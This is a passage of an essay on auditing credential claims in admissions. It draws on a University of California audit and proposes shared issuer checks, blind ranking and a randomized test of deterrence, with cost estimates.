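The University of California has a contractor ask a random sample of undergraduate applicants to document one item, such as an award or a job, before it makes admissions decisions. Its *Systemwide Audit of Undergraduate Admissions* (2020) reports that the university typically cancels nearly 100 applications a year because the applicant doesn't respond, and fewer than six because the applicant admits falsifying something.

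Advocates of early checks could argue that many of the applicants who did not respond were liars who gave up, while opponents could argue that most were honest teenagers who missed a message or lost interest. The auditors counted 2,000 checks during the audit period. If that meant about 1,000 a year, the share of applicants with a false claim could be from about 0.5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, depending on how many of those who did not respond had lied. It could be higher if some forged documents passed.

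The checks were also uneven in quality. The auditors criticised the contractor for accepting a computer printout of an applicant's results in riding competitions because it had no seal, letterhead or signature, all of which an image model can now add. The university had also excused 21 applicants from providing evidence, and in nearly half of those cases reviewers could have followed up but did not.

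A better audit would confirm claims with their issuers, and several programmes could share the work. If 20 programmes each checked one important claim for each of 100 randomly chosen applicants, at $30 a lookup, each programme would pay $3,000. If they found 20 forgeries among the 2,000 applicants, the true forgery rate would probably be between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent. Staff would have to follow up when an issuer didn't reply, by phone if necessary, and record how many of those applicants turned out to be honest. The programmes would also have to tell all applicants about the audit in advance.

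Reviewers should rank the applicants without seeing the results of the credential checks. The programmes could then count how many forgers would have passed each round and how many honest applicants those forgers would have displaced, and remove the forgers before making any awards. To measure deterrence, a random half of the programmes could announce that they check every applicant, and the other half that they check finalists.

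These figures would show whether early checks are worth their extra cost. In the fellowship example, checking everyone costs $58,800 more than checking the finalists. If the fellowship valued each restored place at $5,000, early checks would have to restore about 12 places that checking provisional finalists and using a reserve list could not.
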